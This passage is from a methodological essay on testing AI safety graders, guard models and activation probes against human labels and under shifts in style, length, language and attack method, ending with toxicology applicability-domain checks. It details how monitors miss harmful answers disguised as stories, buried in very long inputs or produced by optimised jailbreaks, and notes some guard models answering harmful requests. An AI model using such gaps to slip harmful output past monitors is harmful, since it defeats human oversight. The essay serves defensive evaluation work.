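Step 4 uses a paired t-test. For each item, subtract the grader's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) from the rater's. If the differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s* over *n* items, then

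$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

and a strongly negative *t* favours the grader. With fewer than 30 items, a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is safer.

A larger margin makes the test easier to pass. In experiments with several models and ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The margins they suggest are largest when the raters are experts. That is a poor default for a safety evaluator, where the harm from a wrong label may far outweigh the money saved on experts, though it makes sense if the main concern is the price of expert time. They accept other margins if the researcher can justify them, including by the consequences of mistakes, and they suggest requiring a higher winning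 rate when the stakes are high. A team should set the margin and the required winning rate before it sees the results.

### An example with three raters

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, each label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. The margin is 0.1 because they are crowd-workers. All three agree on 80 answers, and the grader disagrees with them on 6 of those. On each of the other 20, one rater disagrees with the other two. The grader agrees with the majority on 16 of these, where the lone rater is A on ten, B on five and C on one. It agrees with the lone rater on the remaining four.

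To compare the grader with A, take B and C as the reference. The grader does better than A on the ten answers where A alone disagreed and the grader didn't. A does better than the grader on the six where the grader contradicted all three raters. The other 84 are ties. So the grader wins or ties on 94 answers and A on 90. The same method gives the other two rows:

| Rater left out | Grader wins or ties | Rater wins or ties | Mean difference | p-value | Grader beats rater |
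|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | −0.04 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 94% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.004 | Yes |
| C | 94% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.029 | No |

The grader counts as beating B despite doing slightly worse, because the gap is well within the margin. It doesn't beat C, whose p-value would normally be significant, because the correction lowers the threshold for the largest of the three p-values to 0.027. The grader beats two of the three raters, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

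Suppose the raters agreed on only ten unsafe answers and the grader's six errors were all among them. The grader would have missed six of the ten and still passed, because a missed unsafe answer counts the same as any other error in this test. Recall therefore has to be measured separately.

Calderon and colleagues found a version of this problem in SummEval, the benchmark of text summaries. Raters had given 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency. Mistral, a small open model, passed the test on consistency because it also gave the top mark most of the time, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time. But across the whole benchmark, Mistral's marks had a correlation of 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, which would be sensible for almost any safety test.

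### Raters who label different items

The test also requires the same raters to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the original team and others, removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. This is repeated on many random resamples of the items. By default, the grader passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, for instance, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

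In simulations with 200 items, this version accepted 98% of the graders more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate graders. On a set of images with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

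Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 datasets, testing 201 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 35% of these with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt.

One of the datasets, DICES-350, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the team used each model's best prompt and pooled all the raters. When the team tested the models against 13 demographic groups of raters separately, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters. So a company whose policy is meant to reflect the views of different groups should test its evaluator against each group separately.

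On DICES-350, alpha among the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. In their simulations, a grader that assigned labels at random began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the grader shares with the raters, because if both rate a persuasive but dangerous answer as safe, the test counts that as agreement.

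### A grader that passed on one kind of answer and failed on another

A grader can pass the test on some parts of a task and fail it on others. When Calderon and colleagues asked models to describe images of skin lesions, every model passed the test on questions about colour, but the models struggled with shape.

The source of the material can matter too, according to *BenGER*, a study of German law exams by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026). The study isn't about safety, but the team applied the alternative annotator test to the same grader twice, once on answers written by people and once on answers from language models.

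They took 15 exam-style cases and chose three solutions to each: one by a person without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five and the person who created the case marked each solution out of 100. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, used the same marking scheme.

They ran the test in two ways. The first used the reviewers as the reference, as described above. The second, meant for situations with only one trusted expert, treated the case creator's mark as correct and compared how close the grader and each reviewer came to it. This variant could be useful in AI safety too, since a team may only be able to get one virologist.

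| | Human-written (30 solutions) | Model-written (15 solutions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winning rate against the single expert | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Winning rate against the reviewers | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference from the reviewers' mark | −0.01 | −0.47 |

In both versions, the grader passed the test on human-written solutions and failed it on model-written ones. Comparing average marks would not have revealed the failure, because the grader's average was within half a point of the reviewers' average on both kinds of solution. Its errors on individual solutions were larger, but they cancelled out.

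The samples are very small, so part of the drop may just be due to a lack of data. On model-written solutions, the grader did better than one reviewer on six out of nine, but nine solutions are too few for that result to be significant. Even the 0.60 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.95. The two groups also aren't cleanly separate, because half of the "human-written" solutions had AI help.

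Still, sample size doesn't explain everything. Nagl and colleagues checked whether the grader's mark or another reviewer's was closer to the remaining reviewers' marks. The grader's was closer on 13 of 19 human-written solutions, but on only 1 of 11 model-written ones. The reviewers were about equally consistent on both kinds of solution, with the reliability of their average mark at 0.87 out of 1 for model-written solutions and 0.88 for those that people had written without AI. Of the six graders the team tried, two passed on the human-written solutions and none on the model-written ones.

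So a pass only applies to material like that in the reference set, because the test compares the grader's errors with the raters' errors on particular items, and either can change when the items do. BenGER doesn't establish that safety graders also do worse on model-written text. But they mostly assess model-written text, so a team that has checked its grader only on harmful answers written by people doesn't know whether the grader would pass the test on the outputs it will grade.

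Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, applying one statistical correction across all the comparisons, and reporting how many domains the grader passes in. They acknowledge that this becomes impractical with hundreds of domains.

### Two favourable studies

Other recent studies found that graders matched human labels well. Westminster City Council in London tested an assistant that answers questions using the council's website. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how two people and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, rated 118 conversations from internal testing before the public launch. Some testers had deliberately tried to provoke refusals. There was no significant difference between the human and model ratings on six of seven qualities, including relevance, toxicity and whether the assistant's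 messages were harmful. A further analysis favoured equivalence over a difference by factors of 3.8 to 14.1. The model gave much lower ratings than the people did on the seventh quality, conciseness. The council then used the model to rate all 865 conversations.

This is good evidence that the grader's ratings weren't systematically higher or lower than the human ones, but weaker evidence that they agreed about particular conversations. If the raters flagged three conversations as harmful and the grader flagged three different ones, their ratings could still come out as equivalent in this comparison. BenGER's grader failed on model-written solutions even though its average mark was almost right. The two human raters also agreed only moderately on whether the assistant's messages were harmful, with an alpha of about 0.65, compared with at least 0.97 on toxicity and relevance.

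Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested graders on material closer to AI safety. They started with 37 models and five prompt styles and narrowed these down in stages. The best combination, GPT-4o instructed to reason step by step, reached an F1 of 96%. The test set had 534 items in eight categories, including harmful behaviour, illegal activity, malicious code and jailbreaks. Most were single answers in English from fairly small or old models, and one person labelled all the items.

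With only one rater, there is no way to tell whether the grader did as well as a second person would have. The set also contained only 34 jailbreak items, and Biskupski and Kleber balanced the labels so that about half of the items were unsafe. A grader with 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 96% on such a set, but only 49% if 2% of answers were unsafe.

Some models also failed to return a verdict on the worst material. Content filters blocked so many prompts that the researchers had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful answers. On the jailbreak items, several open models returned a correctly formatted verdict only 74% to 85% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. A team that leaves such cases out will overestimate how well the grader does on them. If the team would treat a missing verdict as "safe"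 in practice, it should count every unsafe answer without a verdict as a miss.

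## Testing the evaluator on the material it will meet in use

In use, a grader will score answers from models that didn't exist when the team collected its reference set, and a monitor will read whatever users type. So the team also needs to test the evaluator on material that differs from the reference set in ways that real material probably will. For most evaluators, seven differences are worth testing:

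| What changes | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Model under assessment | Label answers from several models, including the newest, and report each separately |
| Prompting method | Compare plain requests with rewritten and automatically generated ones |
| Harm category | Sample every category in the policy, including the subtle ones |
| Language | Translate labelled cases and add text by native speakers |
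| Style | Rewrite the same answers as news reports or stories |
| Length | Place the same harmful passage in short and very long inputs |
| Format | Include lists, code and conversations with several turns |

Style and length are the easiest features to test, because the team can change one of them in a labelled case without changing the harmful content. Someone still has to check that the rewriting didn't change the correct label. If it didn't, and the evaluator's verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

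A new model's answers differ from those of earlier models in many ways at once, so they need new labels. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 unsafe answers from each model. Four models, five prompting methods, six harm categories and six languages make 720 combinations, too many to label 200 unsafe answers for each. The team has to choose the combinations that will be most common in use, or those in which a miss would do the most harm.

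### Four graders on answers to adversarial prompts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* varied the model, the prompting method and the harm category together. The team drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's test set and put them to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They used five prompting methods. The first sent the plain request repeatedly, and the second had another language model reword it. Two others added text that a program had optimised, one of them using a grader's scores. The fifth was Best-of-N.

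Raters scored each answer for compliance, not usability, from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, where a 3 meant partial compliance, with caveats or missing steps. The team reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

From the 6,642 labelled answers, the team took a subset of 2,746 in which half the answers for each model and prompting method were harmful. They ran four graders on it: the HarmBench grader, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, and JailJudge's low AUROC suggests that a badly chosen threshold wasn't the main reason for the poor accuracy.

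The shifts also interacted. Answers to plain requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama 3.1 8B, but considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma model. So a team can't measure the effect of a prompting method on one model and assume it will be the same on another.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the sample size as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another; the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. Average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The paper calls the full set "relatively balanced", although only 22% of the answers were harmful. The swapped percentages mentioned earlier make this harder to notice. None of these problems affects the main result much.

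### Why accuracy was so close to chance

The way the team selected the answers matters more, because people labelled only those that StrongREJECT had flagged. Every harmless answer in the dataset is therefore one that StrongREJECT got wrong, and other graders probably make many of the same mistakes.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 300 are harmful. The first grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 270 + 970 = 1,240 flagged answers, of which 22% are harmful, as in the study. A second grader has the same overall error rates and tends to make the same mistakes:

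| | Harmful answers the second grader flags | Harmless answers it flags | Accuracy if half are harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 answers | 270 of 300 (90%) | 970 of 9,700 (10%) | 90% |
| The 1,240 that the first grader flagged | 257 of 270 (95%) | 776 of 970 (80%) | 58% |

So a grader that is right 90% of the time could have scored 58% in this study. The real graders may have been less accurate than 90%, but we can't tell from this study. We also can't use it to measure their recall on all the outputs, because no human reviewed the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

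Results were much better on a set without this filter. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested a dedicated safety classifier on 596 human-labelled answers from the HarmBench grader's own validation set. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. That set may be unusually easy, so performance on a full set of adversarial outputs probably lies between the two results.

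The study's main result has two other limitations. The graders were small models from 2024, and some had a different endpoint from the raters. Llama Guard 3, for instance, detects content in Meta's hazard categories, so some of its "errors" may reflect a different definition of harm.

The study's result is still a problem for anyone who tests attacks with graders like these. A tester who runs an attack and then looks at the flagged answers is looking at the same kind of filtered set, and four out of five flags in the study's set were false alarms. Running a second grader over the first one's flags wouldn't have helped much, since the study did roughly that.

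### Correcting success rates for false alarms

Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the grader flags any of the resulting answers as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. Suppose attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, while attack B has a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60%. The corrected rates are 18% for A and 30% for B, so the ranking reverses. In their results, the correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first to last.

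The correction makes sense if the tester keeps one flagged answer per request. If there are *n* flagged answers and each has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful is 71% for five flagged answers and 92% for ten, if the grader's errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. But answers to the same request tend to be alike, and a model that always dodges a request in the same misleading way could produce ten false alarms, so someone should read a few of the flagged answers. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision also doesn't account for harmful answers that the grader missed, so the corrected rate can be too low.

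Human raters didn't find the answers more harmful as the optimised attacks went on, and the answers didn't become easier to judge. This result also comes from flagged answers only. The team thinks the filter made the early answers look more harmful than a random sample would have, because it removed most of the refusals.

They also propose testing models only on requests whose answers are easy to judge. On the 41 easiest of the 100 requests, the graders' average accuracy rose to about 70%. Part of this gain must be luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the 41 and to measure accuracy. I expect luck accounts for several percentage points, given how few answers there were per request. Dropping the other 59 also changes what the benchmark measures, and the hard requests may well include some of the most dangerous.

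### Graders that agree and are wrong

A common way to improve on one grader is to take a vote among several, which works if their errors are independent. In the same study, the graders were nearly unanimous on several requests but consistently disagreed with the human raters. Averaging the graders' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested how well a grader judged answers that the other three had all misjudged. One grader's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these answers. The graders may share these errors because they all flag too much, rather than because the same sentences mislead them. In that case, most of the answers that three of them misjudge will be harmless, and the fourth will flag those too. A vote among the graders would work equally badly under either explanation.

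*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of shared misses. It tests Jev, a cheap commercial grader that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On a human-labelled test set, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the two graders' errors were independent. The guard model WildGuard missed 16.

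Disagreement within a panel can also be systematic. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used the majority vote of seven safety graders as its label. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only about 0.23. One pair of graders agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.668), while another agreed hardly more than chance would predict (0.033). The paper attributes part of this to some graders looking for compliance and others looking for listed types of content. The verdict of such a panel depends on how many graders of each type it includes. It would be better to give all the graders the same endpoint and then check the panel's verdicts against human labels, as if it were a single grader.

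### The same answer in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran a simple paired test of style. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the graders' verdicts, and agreed with the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each grader missed:

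| Grader | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench grader | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Lists made almost no difference, but stories tripled the HarmBench grader's misses, from 6 of 50 to 18. WildGuard missed only five more answers, so its increase is less certain. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful stories than harmful originals, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Eiras and colleagues conclude that safety graders need "clearer applicability domains". Their data would support leaving stories out of the HarmBench grader's domain until someone has tested more of them.

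General-purpose models can have the same weakness. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders label the same set of answers, each as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Many of the prompts disguised a harmful request, for instance as fiction or a question about the past. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the 900 answers from one model as compliance. It still agreed with a stronger grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them, because most were plain refusals.

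The small graders classified most of the compliant answers as evasive. In another set of 900, Gemini identified 26 compliant answers to prompts framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B identified none of these, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b identified all 26. The grading instructions may have contributed, since they described evasion as deflecting into fiction or educational overviews without harmful detail. The small models apparently treated the fiction as evasion and missed the harmful detail in the answers.

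Bin Safi suggests counting how often the grader uses each label, which takes almost no extra work. Llama 3.1 8B's counts of 180 evasions and zero compliant answers would have been a reason to read some of the evasions. These errors also go in the opposite direction from StrongREJECT's false alarms, so a tester can't assume that graders always exaggerate how well an attack works.

### Violence, financial advice and language

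Harm categories differ in how clear the correct answer is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six graders on 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, visas and hiring, and on 56 requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered every request, and the team machine-translated the requests and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

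They measured how well the graders agreed about whether each answer was safe, using Krippendorff's alpha. On violence, alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. On advice, it was slightly below zero in every language, which is no better than chance, even though the graders gave the same verdict 74% to 79% of the time. (The paper's French and Farsi results for advice are identical in every figure, so one row is probably a copying error.)

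Much of the disagreement about advice seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while other graders accepted nearly all of them. The graders were asked whether the response was safe, but their instructions didn't say whether a model should give such advice. A clearer endpoint would probably resolve much of this disagreement, and more testing wouldn't resolve it without one.

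Individual graders also changed their verdicts when only the language changed. Haiku's verdicts on the safety of advice matched across languages about 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 87% of the time. In one case, Gemini called an English answer safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, even though the English answer lacked them too. Rewording the English answers had similar effects. Gemini's verdicts matched 78% of the time across the rewordings, which included shorter and longer versions.

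This study used no human labels, so it can measure the graders' consistency but not their accuracy. Six graders that agree about violence could all be wrong. But when a grader gives conflicting verdicts on the same content, one of the verdicts must be wrong, and finding such cases requires no human labour.

A change of language doesn't always make an evaluator less reliable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers to prompts in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed well with that person on which answers gave usable harmful content (a kappa of 0.86), and its reliability was stable across the three groups. This result could be better than those in the six-language study because the grader was stronger than most of the graders there, or because the question was more specific.

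Even strong models can be unreliable graders in some harm categories. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three frontier models as graders of mental-health conversations and concluded that none was reliable for grading safety. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains and found that different models did well in different domains. Performance was more consistent within a domain. For example, a model that did well on private messages also tended to do well on other social media. If this consistency holds more widely, a team can start with one good test for each broad category and subdivide only the categories where the evaluator does badly.

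### Tests of newer graders

Most of the graders above are old or small, and results with newer ones are mixed. The best results come from narrow tasks. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, two experts scored 400 answers and settled their disagreements. GPT-5 used the same reference answers and criteria, and agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.87 on one part of the benchmark and 0.86 on the other, with false positive rates of 4.5% and 5.9%. Rescoring five models with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed their measured accuracy by about one percentage point on average. These results are very good, but every answer in the check had already taken the correct general form of response, which may have made the answers easier to grade.

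Capable graders still differ a lot on disguised requests. Bin Safi left out the small models that almost never reported compliance and found that the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. In one set, Llama 3.3 70B counted 12.2% of answers as compliant, Claude Opus 5 22.0% and gpt-oss-20b 24.8%. Human labels on a sample of answers implied a rate of 27.1% for the whole set. The sample was small, but it suggests that the graders with the higher rates were closer to human judgement.

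Small decisions about a grader's instructions can affect its results as much as the choice of model. Bin Safi had to decide, for example, how to label an answer that explains how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. This and two other decisions raised Claude Opus 5's share of non-refusal labels from 42.3% to 58.7% but hardly changed its share of compliant labels. A team should settle such cases in its policy before it compares graders, or it may mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in performance.

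In the least encouraging result, stronger graders missed most of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with Jev's scores and had two people label 200 of its answers. Ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The newer graders did help where Jev was unsure. Among those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 58.1% for GPT-4o mini.

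Ten answers are very few, and the raters often disagreed (kappa 0.21). None of the ten had a "harmful" label from both raters, so they may be borderline cases on which a careful person could side with the graders. Neither this result nor the good one on embodied AI settles how a current frontier grader would do on a full set of adversarial outputs. A team that wants to know whether a newer grader has fixed an old weakness should collect misses that several raters agree on.

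### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Another problem with testing monitors is that their developers may have trained them on the same public benchmarks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it had scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

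These drops don't all show that unfamiliar prompts were harder, because the two sets also had different mixtures of benign and harmful prompts. The public set contained hundreds of benign prompts, while 135 of the 145 new ones were supposed to be harmful. Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B correctly allowed 97% of benign prompts and caught 22% of harmful ones. At those rates, its accuracy on the new set would be about 27%, and it scored 24.8%. So nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the mixture, with little sign that the new prompts were harder for it. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 83%, far above its actual score, so its drop must have another cause.

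The cause may be that Qwen3Guard had learned the public prompts or their style, or it may be the new prompts themselves. Young wrote them, and many put the request in a professional setting. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Anyone could reasonably ask that, so a guard model that allows it hasn't obviously made a mistake. Reviewers agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), but they may have shared Young's view of what the prompts were for. Also, the sources listed in the dataset description add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated total of 1,445.

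A team should write some new test prompts, including benign ones in the same style, and keep them private. People who don't know the purpose of the test should label the prompts. The team should compare recall and false positive rate separately.

Young found two further problems that an ordinary accuracy figure would hide. In 13.6% of its responses, Nvidia's Nemotron guard model answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Some models were also sensitive to the template used to present the prompt. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% over seven templates, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. A result for ShieldGemma therefore applies only to the template the tester used.

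### Activation probes on long inputs

Length caused the clearest failure, and developers have made the most progress in fixing it. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, running a probe takes far less computation than running a second language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

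Most of the probes were trained on short inputs only. For the long tests, harmful requests were placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code, and harmless inputs were made in a similar way. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). An existing design, the attention probe, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A simpler probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of the long attacks. A 100-token request is about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token input, so averaging almost erases it. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but evidently not enough to catch most long attacks.

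The team found several repairs:

| Evaluator | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positive rate on long inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

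Training on long inputs worked best, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The cheaper fix was to score short stretches of text separately and use the highest score, so that harmless code elsewhere couldn't lower the result. This can cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more stretches that might be wrongly flagged. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack, so a team measuring only recall would have chosen it, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs.

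Using a language model instead of a probe did not reliably catch long attacks either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of them, compared with 11% of short ones. Sending the 8% of cases where the window-based probe's confidence was lowest to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower overall error than using either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used what the team learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

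None of these repairs helped as much with conversations or disguised requests. The window-based probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story or scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Given these figures, a developer could reasonably include long single requests in the window-based probe's domain, but would need something else to catch disguised requests.

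## Drawing the boundary: the methods of toxicology

Researchers testing an evaluator can first sort the material into sets, such as long inputs and disguised requests. In use, cases arrive unsorted, so a team needs a way to check whether each new case resembles material on which the evaluator is reliable. Toxicologists have been developing such checks for over twenty years for models that predict whether a molecule is toxic. Most of their methods compare the new molecule with those in the model's training data.

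### Turning a molecule into numbers

A program needs numbers, called descriptors, to compare two molecules. Simple descriptors include molecular weight, the number of halogen atoms, the number of hydroxyl groups attached to aromatic rings, and logP, a logarithmic measure of how much better a substance dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. With these four descriptors, phenol is represented as (94, 0, 1, 1.5) and pentachlorophenol, an old wood preservative, as (266, 5, 1, 5.1). Each molecule is a point in a four-dimensional space, and the training set is a cloud of points.

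*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) reports that thousands of descriptors exist. In the studies it reviewed, the choice of descriptors seemed to depend partly on the researchers' experience and software. That choice determines which differences a domain check can detect. For example, a check based on molecular weight and the number of halogens would miss what makes the esters described earlier reactive, because moving the halogen atom changes neither.

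A fingerprint is a more detailed description, a long row of ones and zeros that records which small structures a molecule contains. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, used fingerprints with 1,024 positions. A program looks at each atom and its surroundings up to two bonds away, and puts a one in the position assigned to that arrangement. If two molecules have *a* and *b* ones, and *c* of these are in the same positions, the Tanimoto distance between them is

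$$d = 1 - \frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0, and fingerprints with nothing in common have a distance of 1. If one fingerprint has 40 ones, the other has 50, and they share 30, the distance is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5.

### Descriptor ranges

The simplest rule accepts a new compound if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. The earlier alcohol example used this rule with one descriptor. With two descriptors the accepted region is a rectangle, and with more it is a box.

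Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, point out that the box ignores correlations between descriptors. Suppose the training compounds have molecular weights between 100 and 500 and logP values between 0 and 6, and the heavier ones always have the higher logP. A compound with a molecular weight of 480 and a logP of 0.2 is inside both ranges, but in a corner of the box with no training compounds.

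One solution is to rotate the axes to follow the main directions in which the training compounds vary, and then draw the box. Another is to use the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training compound. The hull cuts off the empty corners but becomes hard to compute with many descriptors. Neither method detects holes in the middle of the training set.

### Leverage

Leverage measures how far a compound is from the centre of the training set, taking into account how much the descriptors vary and how they are correlated:

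$$h = x^{\mathsf T}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}x$$

Here *X* is a table with one row per training compound and one column per descriptor, plus a column of ones for the model's constant term, and *x* is the corresponding list of numbers for the new compound. The middle part of the formula gives more weight to distance in directions where the training compounds vary little. With *N* training compounds and *K* descriptors, the average leverage in the training set is (*K* + 1)/*N*. The usual warning threshold is three times this average.

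The alcohols show how the method works. The training set has five of them, with two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms. Each extra carbon adds the same weight, so counting carbons gives the same leverage as using molecular weight. With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to

$$h = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

The mean is 4.4 carbons and the squared deviations from it sum to 17.2, so the leverage is 0.22 for pentanol, 0.87 for methanol, 0.95 for octanol and 1.43 for nonanol. The warning threshold is 3 × 2/5, or 1.2. Methanol and octanol, which the range rule excludes, are therefore inside the domain by leverage, and nonanol is outside it. The threshold is this lenient because there are only five training compounds. *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (Tetko, Sushko and colleagues, 2008) describes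 a model with six descriptors and 644 training compounds, for which the threshold would be about 0.033.

In a linear model, the variance of the prediction error for a new compound is σ²(1 + *h*), where σ² is the variance of the noise and *h* is the compound's leverage. At a leverage of 0.033, the typical error is less than 2% larger than at zero leverage, and that increase alone seems too small to justify rejecting a compound. But the formula assumes that the relationship is still linear at that point, and Tetko and colleagues justify the threshold on the grounds that this assumption becomes doubtful far from the data.

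Leverage also misses gaps in the training data. If the training compounds form two separate groups, a compound halfway between them has the lowest possible leverage, even though no training compounds are near it. The Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to leverage, has the same weakness. Researchers have also applied this distance to the activations of language models.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

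A check based on neighbours can detect holes, because it measures the distance to the closest training compounds instead of to the centre. Hosni and colleagues used three neighbours and the following steps:

1. For each training compound, average the Tanimoto distances to its three nearest neighbours in the training set.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these averages.
3. For the new compound, average the distances to its three nearest training compounds.
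4. Subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation to get a z-score.
5. Put the compound outside the domain if a distance at least this large would occur 5% of the time or less under a normal distribution, which means a z-score above about 1.64.

Suppose the training compounds have a mean neighbour distance of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Two new compounds arrive:

| | Distances to three nearest | Average | z-score | Verdict |
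|---|---|---:|---:|---|
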